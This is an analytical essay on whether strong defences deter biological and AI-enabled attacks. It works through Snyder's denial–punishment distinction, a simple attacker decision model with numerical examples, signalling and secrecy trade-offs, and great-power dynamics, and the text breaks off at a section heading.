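# Deterrence by denial in AI and biological conflict: whether strong defences stop attackers from trying

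## What deterrence by denial means and why it is proposed for AI and biological threats

Deterrence by denial means trying to prevent an attack by convincing potential attackers that they will fail or lose more than they gain. Suppose a government or armed group is considering releasing a pathogen in a rival's cities. Its planners learn that the rival tests wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens, can produce a diagnostic test in days and can contain an outbreak within weeks. They decide that the release would kill few people and might identify them as the attackers, so they give up the plan.

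Many people who plan for biological threats, and for attacks that artificial intelligence makes easier, count on some form of deterrence by denial. They want better vaccines, sensors and software security to limit the harm from an attack, and they add that most attackers who see such defences will not try. Evidence for this second claim is much harder to get than for the first, which concerns medicine and engineering, because deterrence depends on what attackers believe and want. An abandoned plan leaves little trace, and where no attack came, there may never have been a plan.

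### Denial, punishment and defence

The vocabulary dates from the early nuclear age, when a group of mostly civilian scholars tried to work out how the new weapons had changed war and politics. *Legacies Worth Considering*, a US Army War College publication, describes them as more interested in using threats than in using weapons. One of them, the political scientist Glenn Snyder, expanded a distinction from his 1959 Princeton monograph into a book, *Deterrence and Defense* (Snyder, 1961).

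Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by shaping what they expect to gain or lose. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm in return, such as bombing an invader's cities. Deterrence by denial makes an attack look likely to fail or not worth what it would take, for example by convincing an invader that its army will not get through. Snyder had armies in mind, and by denial he meant forces that could block an enemy "from making territorial gains" (quoted in Zilincik and Sweijs, 2023, *Beyond deterrence*). He also conceded that the line between denial and punishment is not absolutely sharp. Soldiers who hold a border kill invaders, so denial also inflicts harm.

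The definition of deterrence by denial has changed slightly since 1960. The Royal Australian Navy's Sea Power Centre (2025) gives the 1960 wording, in which the defender must be able to deny the other side any gains from its move, and a current one, in which the defender denies the aggressor "confidence in attaining its objectives". The difference matters because gains depend on how good the defence is, whereas confidence depends on the attacker's perceived chance of success, which may be higher or lower than the true chance.

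Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, compares Snyder's two kinds of deterrence, punishment and denial. Punishment threatens more damage, but the defender is less likely to carry it out because the destruction would be so great and the other side could retaliate in kind. The attacker also finds the damage hard to estimate. Denial threatens less damage with more certainty, and the attacker can estimate it beforehand because a lot of official information is available. This last advantage applies to conventional forces, and it is less clear that a foreign planner could look up how well a vaccine programme or a computer network would withstand an attack.

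Snyder also distinguished deterrence, which works on an enemy's intentions, from defence, which reduces the enemy's capability to do damage. Either can succeed where the other fails. On the Himalayan frontier, a case Zilincik and Sweijs mention, India placed troops in difficult mountain terrain to deny China territory. The troops did not deter China from attacking, but their defence held, and China withdrew after making no inroads in the clashes of September 1967.

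Biological defence has the same gap. *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons* (Parthemore and Weber, 2021) describes a Pentagon programme whose mission is to let American forces fight and win where someone has used chemical or biological weapons. That mission is about surviving an attack, but Parthemore and Weber, both former Pentagon officials in this field, also want defences so good that adversaries do not develop or use the weapons at all. The deterrent effect of a defence consists of the attacks that nobody tries because of it, and is additional to any harm the defence prevents when someone does attack.

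Parthemore and Weber's best example of the further step is Able Response, a series of exercises that the United States and South Korea ran between 2011 and 2015 to practise for a North Korean biological attack. They say the aim was partly to make Pyongyang question the value of launching one, and they also credit the collaboration for South Korea's quick early response to COVID-19. That response was visible, but to support the claim about deterrence they offer only what the organisers intended, with no evidence of how anyone in Pyongyang reacted.

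### How a defender can deny

A defender can deny an attacker in three ways. The most direct is to stop the attack, for example by keeping the attacker from obtaining a pathogen or by patching a software flaw before anyone exploits it. According to Zilincik and Sweijs, a defender can stop an attack by destroying the attacker's means in advance, stalling the attack on its way, or blunting it during the fight. Their examples of destroying the means in advance include Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberweapon that sabotaged Iranian nuclear facilities, so a strategy of denial can involve a good deal of offensive action.

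Another way to deny attackers what they want is to limit the harm an attack does. Anthrax, for example, does not pass from person to person, but Parthemore and Weber warn that spreading it over a large population could kill millions. Antibiotics already in place, rehearsed procedures for handing them out and widespread vaccination would sharply reduce the deaths, so an attacker who wanted mass death would achieve much less of it. Some writers call this deterrence by resilience, which means deterring attacks by showing that the damage will be limited and quickly repaired, and they treat it as separate from denial. Most proposals for deterring biological attacks take this approach.

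The remaining way to deny attackers what they want is to stop them from hiding. Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack, or whether an outbreak or a failure was an attack at all. An attacker who needs to stay anonymous, such as a government that wants a rival's epidemic to look natural, loses part of the gain if investigators can trace the pathogen. An attacker who plans to claim responsibility loses nothing this way. Attribution also makes retaliation possible, so it can deter by threat of punishment as well as by denial.

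Defences cannot deter an attacker who does not know about them. The US Defense Department lists capability, communication, comprehension and credibility as the four requirements for deterrence, though some versions replace "comprehension" with "commitment". In a March 2026 account on DVIDS, the US military's media service, capability means getting surveillance, AI-driven detection and medical countermeasures to the forces quickly, starting in the Indo-Pacific. Communication means telling adversaries explicitly that the United States can deny them the benefits of a biological attack. Credibility includes the technical ability to trace an attack. Comprehension means that the adversary understands the message, and it is the requirement over which the defender has least control.

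*A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* (2026) concludes that the United States lacks a holistic strategy for deterring biological weapons and has not fully implemented or communicated the strategy it does have. The National Defense University produced the study for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, using the Pentagon's framework as a model and drawing on interviews and two expert workshops.

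### Why punishment looks weak here

The case for deterrence by denial rests heavily on the problems with threatening retaliation. A state has to know whom to retaliate against, and in a disease outbreak it may not even know whether anyone is to blame. In Defense News in October 2021, Parthemore and Weber gave the example of COVID-19. Nearly two years after the virus emerged, American intelligence agencies could not say with high certainty whether it had a natural origin or had escaped from a laboratory, while China, Iran and Russia were among those accusing the United States of having made it. A president who had promised to answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons would have had to decide whether to use them despite this uncertainty about the virus's origin.

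A defender also has little to threaten if the attacker is a person who expects to die in the attack or a group with no territory or population to protect.

States do have something to lose, but several of them can hit back. Parthemore and Weber cite the State Department's 2021 finding that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes, and its concerns about research in China and Iran. Russia, North Korea and China have nuclear weapons, so a threat to punish any of them severely carries the risk of a nuclear reply. Yamashita thinks a defender will hesitate for this reason. Parthemore and Weber add that several chemical attacks and many serious cyberattacks took place while the American nuclear threat was in place. But they describe the chemical attacks as limited in scale, and the policy was meant to deter strategic ones, so the threat may have failed against small attacks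 and worked against large ones.

Denial avoids some of these difficulties. A vaccine protects people regardless of who released the virus. Zilincik and Sweijs add that a defender can demonstrate its defences in exercises but can hardly demonstrate its willingness to retaliate, and that defences remain useful after deterrence fails. In Defense News, Parthemore and Weber quote Michael Mazarr of RAND, a policy research organisation, who wrote in 2018 that "most classic studies" find denial inherently more reliable than punishment. His example, though, was a large military force in an aggressor's path. A stock of antibiotics is much less visible than such a force, so the finding may not apply to biological defences.

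Advocates of deterrence by denial would still threaten punishment. Parthemore and Weber want the United States to stop threatening nuclear retaliation for biological attacks, but they would keep the threat of conventional force as part of the denial approach. Robert Kadlec, a senior Pentagon official, said in March 2026 that those who use biological weapons "will regret their choice". An attacker who holds back therefore faces both strong defences and the threat of punishment, and it will be difficult to tell which one deterred them.

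### The offence–defence balance

Discussions of AI and biology often put the hope for denial in terms of the offence–defence balance, an idea that *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces to international relations and military strategy, where analysts use it to judge how likely conflict is. In its simplest form it is a ratio:

offence–defence balance = cost of the attack : cost of defending against it

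An essay on the blog The Course Correct describes an invented country that wants to seize half of a mountainous neighbour. If the invasion costs three times as much as the defence that would stop it, the balance is 3:1 and favours the defender. If the invader wants the whole country instead, the neighbour must spread its small population thinly, so defence becomes more expensive relative to attack and the balance falls to 1:1. Against another neighbour with an exposed coast, the same invader might face a balance of 1:2, which favours the attacker.

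So a balance belongs to a particular pair of opponents and a particular aim. To say that biology as such favours offence, as people in biosecurity often do, leaves out who is attacking whom and for what. The ratio also leaves out how much each side can afford and how badly the attacker wants the prize. A rich attacker can pay three times what a poor defender pays and think it a bargain. And a favourable ratio protects nobody until the defender has actually spent the money. (Where either side might strike first there are two ratios, and multiplying them gives a compound balance, which matters mainly between great powers.)

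### Who relies on the deterrent effect, and who doubts it

Parthemore and Weber state the claim most plainly. They want to make biological attacks meant for mass effect "so ineffective as to be futile", and they think the technology to do this arrived during the pandemic. South Korea developed one COVID-19 test in two weeks. An American vaccine candidate entered clinical trials in just over a month, and the rest of discovery, testing and approval took about 11 months, instead of the usual ten years or more. Eleven months is remarkably fast for a vaccine, but far too slow to contain an outbreak within weeks. Parthemore and Weber also acknowledge that denial will be credible only if Americans and their leaders are united in confronting biological threats, and by the time they wrote, COVID-19 had killed more than 650,000 people in the United States.

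Defensive acceleration is the policy of speeding up protective technologies so that defenders gain on attackers. Its best-known advocate is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls for technologies that "shift the offense/defense balance toward defense" without giving more power to central authorities. He imagines an outbreak in 2042 in which laboratories sequence the virus, a software update lets pocket air testers detect it, and instructions for making a vaccine are due within weeks. Air filtering has already cut transmission. When about 60% of people also wear masks if a tester detects the virus and stay home if they test positive, each case infects fewer than one other person on average and the outbreak dies away.

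That story does not involve deterrence, because the virus arrives and people cope with it. Buterin comes closer to a claim about attackers when he writes that where defence is hard, a period of war of all against all is likely, followed by rule of the strongest. This implies less fighting where defence is easy, though he is describing whole societies rather than a single attacker's choice.

AI companies took up the language in 2026. OpenAI's *Strengthening Societal Resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announces steps to "advance defensive acceleration in biology" by giving vetted developers and government partners access to advanced models, on the view that frontier AI should "meaningfully advantage" defenders. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (June 2026) presents an action plan for "AI-powered biological resilience". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in a passage of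 "The Adolescence of Technology" quoted by The Course Correct that attack and defence in biology are asymmetric, but that future technology could conceivably shift the balance towards defence. These statements are about who has the advantage and how well societies would cope, and they could all be true without anyone calling off an attack.

The Course Correct makes that further step explicit in what its author considers the strongest case for defensive acceleration, which holds that with good enough defences, risks will fail to materialise and "potential attackers will be deterred". The author doubts this, arguing that defensive technology will do some good but perhaps not deter much, least of all between great powers. In one of the essay's examples, an invented country has a contagious biological weapon but has never used it, for fear that the disease would come back across the border. Its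 neighbour then builds impenetrable walls against invasion, which would also keep the disease in and so make the weapon safer to use. The example is contrived, as the author partly admits by noting that the walls might not stop people from moving about, but it shows how a defence against one kind of attack can invite another.

*Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*, an article in a Georgetown University journal, calls genetically engineered weapons "nearly impossible to deter" because they are so variable and because defenders can neither detect nor attribute them. This argument combines obstacles to punishment with obstacles to denial. Defenders cannot punish an attacker they cannot identify, but a vaccine is just as useful when the attacker is unknown. The main problem for denial is that defenders cannot stockpile against every possible agent or respond to one they have not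 noticed. Harvard's Belfer Center finds both denial and punishment "increasingly insufficient" and proposes a framework of resilience, while *Doubting Deterrence by Denial* suggests that strong defences may only change the kind of arms race that follows.

Denial may not be enough on its own. The National Defense University's *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* calls for credible diplomatic, economic or military responses alongside measures that disrupt an attack or reduce its effects. *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, published in per Concordiam, quotes a book on denial whose editors say that defences need only be good enough to convince a challenger that an attack will fail or require large sacrifices. The editors add that a highly motivated challenger may go ahead even when failure is likely.

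### Three kinds of attacker

A challenger's motivation and knowledge depend a good deal on who it is. Great powers are states with the money, science and armed force to contest others worldwide, here mainly the United States, China and Russia. They can study an opponent's defences for years and design around them. They also have governments that weigh the consequences of an attack, and populations that a contagious weapon could reach. Smaller states with weapons programmes, such as North Korea, also have a government to protect but have far less to spend.

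Organised groups, such as terrorist organisations, have members, money and some ability to plan, but they seldom have a large laboratory. A group that faces a strong defence may switch to another target, weapon or method. This is called substitution, and it looks like success to the defender of the first target.

Individual attackers have the fewest resources, though the Belfer Center argues that AI help with biological knowledge and design, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are giving new actors capabilities that once required a state programme. A lone attacker may never have heard of the defence meant to discourage him, or may not care whether the attack works as planned. It is clear which side is defending against a lone attacker, but this is uncertain between great powers, because in a crisis either one may see a reason to strike first.

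## The attacker's calculation and the conditions for denial to deter

The same defence can deter one attacker and have no effect on another. A simple model explains why by assuming that attackers compare what they expect from an attack with what they expect from their best alternative, and choose whichever looks better. Few attackers would calculate this explicitly, but the model shows which parts of their decision a defence can change.

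### The decision model

Let B be the value of success to the attacker and p the attacker's perceived chance of success, so that the attack brings in pB on average. Trying costs C in money, effort and people, whether or not the attack works. The attacker also sees a chance q that someone will identify and punish them. The punishment would cost P, so on average it costs qP. Finally, S is the value of the best alternative to this attack, which might be to leave things as they are, to negotiate, or to attack something else. The attacker acts if

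pB − C − qP > S

Adding C and qP to both sides and dividing by B gives the break-even chance, p*:

p* = (S + C + qP) / B

An attacker attacks if its perceived chance of success is above p* and holds back if it is below. *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019) uses nearly the same comparison for wars between states, where denial lowers the probability of winning and punishment raises the cost of fighting.

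Every term is the attacker's own estimate. In a review of research on crime, Tyler (2024) reports that the risk people perceive has the most influence on what they do. Many studies instead compare crime rates across whole populations, such as states with and without a death penalty, and Tyler points out that these studies often assume a rational offender without measuring what anyone believed. This evidence concerns the fear of punishment, so it supports treating q as a perception more directly than it supports treating p as one, but there is no obvious reason why people would judge their chance of success more accurately.

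A defence can change several terms at once. Stopping attacks lowers p, limiting the damage lowers B, and tracing attackers raises q. *How to Quantify Deterrence and Reduce Critical Infrastructure Risk* connects this to the US Department of Homeland Security's risk formula, which multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence. Deterrence lowers the threat, so planners who hold the threat fixed will leave out the deterrent effect.

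### One defence, two attackers

Suppose a hostile state and an armed group are both considering an attack, and a defence cuts their perceived chance of success from 0.7 to 0.2. They value success equally and would spend the same on trying. However, the state fears punishment and has a fairly comfortable alternative to attacking, while the group doesn't fear punishment and has no comfortable alternative.

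| | State | Armed group |
|---|---|---|
| Value of success (B) | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of trying (C) | 10 | 10 |
| Expected punishment (qP) | 20 | 0 |
| Best alternative (S) | 30 | 5 |
| Break-even chance (p*) | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Worth of attacking at p = 0.7 | 40 | 60 |
| Worth of attacking at p = 0.2 | −10 | 10 |
| Decision once the defence is in place | Holds back | Attacks |

The state and the group would both attack if there were no defence. The defence deters the state, but the group still attacks, even though its chance of success has fallen by 71%, because attacking is worth 10 to it and its alternative is worth 5.

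The defence was worth building in both cases. If each successful attack does 100 units of harm, the defence reduces the expected harm from the group from 70 to 20. It reduces the expected harm from the state from 70 to zero, but 50 of that reduction would have happened even if the state had attacked, so deterrence accounts for only the other 20. If the defence left an attack with a 0.02 chance of success, deterring a single attempt would prevent only 2 more units of expected harm. Deterrence therefore matters most when a defence is good enough to put attackers off but would still let a fair number of attacks through.

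Deterring one attacker can also take a much stronger defence than deterring another. The state would have held back if its chance of success were below 0.6, whereas the group holds back only below 0.15. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010), in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, use a formula in which an attack succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e), where e is the strength of the defence. By that formula, deterring the state takes a strength of about 0.67, and deterring the group takes about 5.67, which is eight and a half times as much. They chose the formula for convenience and did not base it on measurements, but many defences plausibly have diminishing returns of this kind.

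Reducing the damage may be a cheaper way to deter the group. If quick treatment halves the value of a successful attack to 50, the group's break-even chance of success rises to 0.3, and a defence that leaves it a 0.2 chance is now enough to deter it. This works only if the group wants the damage, because a group that wants attention may get nearly as much from an attack that kills few people.

### Repeated attempts

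The analysis so far assumes that each attacker makes one attempt. Suppose instead that the group can make ten independent attempts, each with a 0.2 chance of success. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 0.11, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89%. With six attempts, the group is more likely to succeed at least once than it was with a single attempt before the defence existed.

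The group also gains more from the campaign than from a single attempt. If it stops at its first success, it makes about 4.5 attempts on average, spends 45 and gains 89, for a net gain of nearly 45, compared with 10 for a single attempt. If attempts cost 1 each instead of 10, and their number were unlimited, the group would find it worthwhile to keep trying at a success rate of about 1%.

The 89% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. A perceived chance of 0.2 could instead mean that a vaccine has an 80% chance of protecting people against the group's pathogen. Releasing the same pathogen ten times would then still have a 20% chance of success, because the vaccine would work against either all ten releases or none. Attempts are closer to independent when each one depends on a different guard or employee making a mistake.

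Attackers also learn from failure. In the model of Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, an attacker who fails concludes that the defence is more likely to be strong, and may give up. A real attacker may instead find out what went wrong and do better next time. Each attempt also gives investigators more evidence. If the police have a 5% chance of finding the group after each attempt, they have about a 40% chance of finding it over ten attempts. Better attribution can therefore limit a campaign even when it would hardly affect a single attempt.

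### Switching to another target or weapon

An attacker's best alternative to attacking one target may be to attack another. Suppose the group could also strike a second target, where success is worth 80, an attempt costs 10 and the probability of success is 0.5. Attacking the second target is then worth 30. The group preferred the first target when it was undefended, because attacking it was worth 60. Once the defence has reduced that value to 10, the group moves to the second target.

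In the model, raising S for the first target from 5 to 30 lifts the break-even chance there to 0.4, which deters the group from attacking it. But if defenders lose as much as the group gains, expected harm falls only from 70 to 40. It could even rise, since an attacker's second choice may do more damage than the first and have ranked second only because it was harder or more expensive.

In Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson's *Choosing What to Protect* (2007), a defender divides resources among several locations, and an attacker observes the division and chooses where to strike. Strengthening one location makes attacks on the others more likely. The defender can use this to steer the attacker, even without knowing exactly what the attacker wants, and sometimes does best by leaving a location undefended. Defences can also divert attacks from one country to another. If each country tries to make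 its neighbour the easier target, they may spend more on defence in total than they would have agreed to jointly.

In the rational-actor model of deterrence that John, Dillon and colleagues present in slides, the attacker chooses the timing and means of an attack as well as the target. C.K.'s essay *Doubting Deterrence by Denial* focuses mainly on the means, arguing that the more general-purpose a technology is, the more easily an attacker can use it to get round a particular defence. A defence may therefore push rivals to develop a wider range of weapons instead of more of the same one, as missile defence did in the Cold War.

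Even if this is true, the defence may not have made things worse. Developing a wider range of weapons takes money and time, and the new weapons may be less effective than the one the defence blocked. C.K. concedes that the outcome depends on whether diversifying costs a rival more than expanding. C.K. also thinks that a strategy of denial would do more harm than good for whole classes of technology, possibly including drones and nanotechnology, but does not estimate the costs of diversifying and expanding for either. The argument gives planners a reason to consider what an attacker would do next, but it does not show that they should leave a known weakness open.

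### The conditions

The model gives six conditions for a defence to deter:

1. The defence works. A bluff can deter for a while, but only until someone tests it.
2. The attacker sees the defence and believes in it. Otherwise the attacker goes on thinking that the chance of success is 0.7.
3. Failure costs the attacker something.
4. Not attacking is tolerable.
5. No easier route to the attacker's aim is open.
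6. Retries are limited, whether by their cost, by time or by the risk of capture.

Some of these can make up for others, because the model adds S, C and qP together. A state that spent nothing and feared no punishment would still not attack if its chance of success was 0.2 and its alternative was worth 30.

That result assumes that attacking means giving up the alternative, as it would if a failed invasion ended trade and brought on a war. But if a secret attack fails and nobody notices, the attacker can carry on as before. Suppose the state in the example could attack secretly, with no fear of punishment, and keep its 30 if it failed. At a 0.2 chance of success, attacking would be worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 30 − 10, or 34. This is more than 30, so the state that held back from an open attack would go ahead with a secret one. For denial to deter such a state, the state has to lose something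 when its attack fails, and often that will happen only if the defender can tell that there was an attack and who carried it out.

An attacker may gain something even from failure. If the armed group values the publicity from a foiled plot at 20 and loses 10 by trying, an attack that is certain to fail still leaves it with 10. That is more than the 5 it would get from its alternative, so even a perfect defence would not deter it.

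Not attacking can become intolerable for a state too. Suppose the government in the example is losing a war or expects a coup, so not attacking is now worth −20 to it instead of 30. Its break-even chance falls from 0.6 to 0.1, and it attacks despite the defence. In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, Zagare criticises earlier deterrence theorists for overlooking the value of the status quo. In one of Zagare's examples, a challenger decides whether to make a demand, the defender decides whether to resist, and the challenger then decides whether to fight. The challenger knows that the defender will resist, but deterrence still fails because the challenger would rather fight than accept the status quo. A defender in this position may gain more by improving the challenger's alternative to fighting than by building further defences.

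### When doubt deters and when it tempts

Attackers rarely know how good a defence is. Suppose the state thinks a defence is equally likely to leave it a 0.7 or a 0.2 chance of success. If it goes by the average, 0.45, it will not attack, because it needs at least 0.6. If the true chance is 0.7, the state would have attacked had it known, so only its uncertainty deterred it.

Now suppose the armed group faces an excellent defence that leaves it only a 0.05 chance of success. The group thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the defence is a sham and that its real chance of success is 0.7. Its average estimate of success is then about 0.21, which is above the 0.15 it needs, so it attacks and will probably fail. Doubt about whether a defence works tends to deter attackers who need to be fairly sure of success and to encourage those who will accept a slim chance.

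Signorino and Tarar, in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, find something similar when they model a state deciding whether to attack another state's ally. Each side is unsure how much the other values war, surrender or the status quo. As this uncertainty grows, the predicted probability of attack moves towards 50%, so an unlikely attack becomes more likely and a likely one becomes less likely.

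An attacker who doubts that a defence works is much more tempted to act if it can test the defence before attacking. Suppose the state's 0.2 chance of success means a one-in-five chance that the defence is useless and a four-in-five chance that it is impenetrable. Attacking blind is worth −10, so the state stays at peace and keeps its 30. But if a small probe costing 2 would reveal whether the defence works, the state could attack only when it is useless, gaining 70 after costs and punishment, and otherwise keep its 30. On average this is worth 38, or 36 after subtracting the cost of the probe. The state will therefore probe, and one time in five it will go on to attack. This assumes that nobody notices or punishes the probe, which may be realistic for a computer network but much less so for an army on a border.

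These calculations assume that the attacker cares only about its average payoff. An attacker who dislikes risk needs a chance of success higher than p* when peace is the safe option. Fear of loss can have the same effect. Compared with the 30 it already has, the state gains 40 if its attack succeeds and loses 60 if it fails. If it weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, its break-even chance rises from 0.6 to 0.75. It would then not have attacked even before anyone built the defence, when its chance of success was 0.7.

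The same fear can also make an attack more attractive. Suppose the state's leaders have recently lost territory and regard the 70 that a successful attack would bring as rightfully theirs. Peace then feels like a loss of 40, and a failed attack like a loss of 100. According to prospect theory, an account of choice under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, each additional loss hurts less than the one before. If the pain grows with the square root of the loss, a failed attack hurts only about 1.6 times as much as peace, and the break-even chance falls to 0.37.

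*More Options for Quantifying Deterrence and Reducing Critical Infrastructure Risk* treats such biases as part of how desirable an attack on infrastructure looks, and therefore as something defenders should consider. They matter most for middling defences. A defence that left the state a 0.5 chance of success would deter it in its ordinary mood but not when it is aggrieved, while one that left a 0.2 chance would deter it in either case. A defender who can get the chance that low does not need to know much about the attacker's psychology.

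### Showing a defence and hiding it

A defender has to convince attackers that a defence works, but doing so may help them defeat it. This is the central problem in *Doubting Deterrence by Denial*. A defender could impress attackers by sharing test results, listing the pathogens that its sensors can detect, or demonstrating how an intrusion alarm works. But an attacker could use the same information to choose a pathogen that is not on the list or a method that does not set off the alarm.

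C.K. adds that spending money does not solve the problem. A large budget shows that a government takes a threat seriously, but the equipment may still be poor. C.K.'s example is the American BioWatch programme. This reasoning is sound, because an expense is convincing only if a defender with a bad defence would find it harder to afford, and a government can pay for bad sensors as easily as for good ones.

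Other signals do separate good defences from bad ones. A government could invite outside experts to try to break through its defences and promise in advance to publish how often they succeed. This promise is much riskier for a government whose defences are a sham than for one whose defences work. Attackers could learn from the published figure that the defences are good without learning how they work, although they would have to trust the testers.

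Claims of strength can sometimes deter attacks even when the attacker cannot check them. *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019) models a defender who is either strong or weak and can freely claim to be either. Defenders will not always tell the truth in this model, because if attackers believed every claim of strength, weak defenders would claim to be strong too. But when defenders mix truth with bluff, the attacker can still learn something from their claims, and in some cases attacks are less frequent than they would be if the claims were uninformative.

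In other cases the defender gains by attracting attacks, which Welburn and his two co-authors call "anti-deterrence". The defender's claims lead the attacker to strike when the defender is strong. When real attacks are more common, the defender less often retaliates against someone who has done nothing. Strength in this model mainly means the ability to retaliate. The result therefore applies to denial only to the extent that retaliation can represent stopping an attack in progress, an interpretation the researchers also suggest.

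Formal models give different answers about whether to show a defence because they make different assumptions about what each side knows. If the attacker already knows everything about the defender except where the guards are, Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz expect openness to be best, since it steers the attacker away from defended targets. If the defender knows something about its own weaknesses that the attacker does not, some defenders do better by hiding or lying, because they can pass for defenders who are better protected or less worth attacking. In one version of the model, a lie works only once because the attacker learns after each round what the defender really did. *On the Value of Exposure and Secrecy of Defense System* warns that a government may also gain less from openness when it does not know what the terrorist wants.

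Strengthening a defence, even quietly, can reveal that it was weak. In Powell's *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007), extra spending on a weak site reduces the losses if attackers strike it, but also suggests to them that the site is weak. If weak sites are at least as hard to improve as strong ones, the defender generally does best to allocate its money the same way however weak the sites are, so that attackers learn nothing. If weak sites are easier to improve, it may be better to protect them and accept the risk of revealing them. A government that suddenly orders a large amount of one vaccine could face the same problem, since rivals may conclude that it had very little before.

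Some defences, however, lose little or no effectiveness when attackers know about them. Cryptographers have long tried to design codes that stay secure when everything except the key is public. An air filter that removes particles of every kind is just as effective when the attacker knows how it works. Zilincik and Sweijs's claim that defenders can demonstrate denial through exercises is most convincing for defences like these, and weaker for a sensor with exploitable blind spots or software that looks for particular tricks. War on the Rocks describes states hiding "perishable" technology and techniques to keep them effective in wartime. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal*, find that states are more willing to reveal a secret capability if it can potentially be duplicated and if they doubt that the adversary can find a countermeasure. In both circumstances, the state loses less by revealing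 it.

C.K.'s dilemma is therefore serious for defences that depend on secrecy but much less serious for others. A defender can also publish what a defence achieves, such as how quickly it can deliver antibiotics to a city, while keeping its detection methods secret. But openness about a narrow defence still encourages attackers to switch weapons. For example, a large stock of anthrax drugs with a well-rehearsed distribution plan gives attackers a good reason not to use anthrax, but possibly also a reason to choose another agent.

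C.K. adds that openness may deter most attackers but leave the few who carry on better informed. Suppose ten attackers each have a 0.2 chance of success. The defender reveals how its defence works, nine give up, and the tenth uses the information to raise its chance to 0.7. If all ten would do equal damage, openness helps, because the expected number of successful attacks falls from 2 to 0.7. If the tenth would do 10 units of damage and the others 1 unit each, expected damage rises from 3.8 units to 7. Whether to reveal such a defence therefore depends on which attackers would remain, and a defender who mainly fears a single catastrophic attack has more reason for secrecy than one who faces many small attacks.

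Deterrence by denial assumes that attackers notice defences. C.K. doubts that groups and lone attackers study them as closely as a state with a large intelligence service does. Publicity aimed at these attackers could also give them ideas for attacks, with either the weapon the defence is meant to stop or another one. C.K. therefore rejects the idea that any good defence automatically deters. A defender who wants to deter may have to pay for public tests and demonstrations that add no protection, and for intelligence about what its enemies believe.

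### Combining denial with punishment

In Nakao's model, a defender divides a fixed budget between denial forces, which can defeat an invasion, and punishment forces, which can hurt the invader's population. Each unit of punishment forces adds the same amount of deterrence. Denial forces add very little at first, because a small army has hardly any chance against a large one. They add much more as the two armies approach equal strength, then little again once the defender is nearly sure to win.

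The best division between punishment and denial therefore depends on the defender's size. In Nakao's numerical example, the aggressor has a strength of 2. A defender with less than about 1.5 should spend everything on punishment, and one with between 1.5 and 2.9 should spend everything on denial. A stronger defender should build denial up to 2.9 and spend the rest on punishment. Nakao suggests North Korea, Japan and the permanent members of the UN Security Council as examples of the three cases, but does not test the model against them.

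The result for weak defenders suggests that half-finished defences may cost a lot and deter nobody. It is uncertain how far this applies to disease or software, because Nakao's formula describes armies fighting each other, where the stronger side has a disproportionate advantage, and vaccines may not work this way. The model also assumes that the defender knows whom to punish and will do it, and both are in doubt after a biological attack.

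Spending on denial may also lead attackers to expect less punishment. *Denial and Punishment in Deterrence*, by Di Lonardo, Kavakli and Tyson, considers leaders who differ in their willingness to retaliate. Those who are unwilling can deter attacks only by building strong defences, so an enemy who sees a government investing heavily in defence may conclude that it does not intend to hit back. In the decision model, the attacker's chance of success (p) falls, but so does the chance of punishment (q). If it is also uncertain how well the new defences will work, the investment can weaken deterrence.

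Better detection can weaken the threat of punishment too. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) models several potential attackers and a defender who wants to retaliate only against the guilty one. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, suspicion shifts towards it, and the others attack more because they are less likely to be blamed. Reducing false alarms always helps, as does detecting more attacks that are easy to attribute. But detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute can lead to more attacks overall. An alarm that used to point to one country could now point to several, so the defender becomes more reluctant to retaliate and every attacker has less to fear. A network of biological sensors that caught more outbreaks without helping to trace them could therefore make attacks less likely to succeed but also less likely to be punished.

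## Why denial may fail between great powers

In the examples so far, one side might attack and the other defended. Great powers can do both, and each has to guess which the other intends. When one builds a defence, its rival will ask whether it is meant to stop an attack or to make it safer for the builder to launch one. Great powers also have far more money to spend on getting past a defence, and their nuclear weapons make others hesitate to punish them.

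### Testing and outspending a defence

A terrorist group may have to attack a defence to find out how good it is, but a great power can test much of a rival's defence at home. It can buy the commercial sensors and security software that the rival uses, look for ways past them, and study the rival's licensed vaccines. This research carries little risk because the rival may never notice it.

The effort a great power puts into getting through the defences depends on how much it values success. Suppose the attacker's chance of success equals its share of the total effort by both sides, each unit of effort lowers the attacker's payoff by 10, and the defender has put in 4 units. An attacker that values success at 100 does best by putting in about 2.3 units, which gives it a 0.37 chance of success and an expected payoff of about 13. If peace is worth 30 to this attacker, as it was to the state in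 the earlier example, it will not attack.

An attacker who values success at 1,000 does best by putting in 16 units of effort against the defender's 4, for a 0.8 chance of success and an expected net gain of 640. The defender has to raise its effort to 64 units to bring that chance back down to 0.2. Even then, the attack is worth 40, more than the 30 from peace. The formula is only an illustration, and real defences may be much easier or harder to beat.

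In this example, a modest fear of punishment would be enough to deter the attacker. If the attacker expected to lose 20 through retaliation, the attack would be worth 20, which is less than the value of peace. But nuclear weapons make such a threat harder to believe, and Glenn Snyder pointed out in 1965 that a stable nuclear balance could make smaller wars more likely for this reason. Political scientists call this the stability–instability paradox. It fits an ambiguous outbreak or a limited cyberattack quite well, but it fits an attack that kills millions much less well, since a nuclear reply to that is believable.

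### Attacking because waiting looks worse

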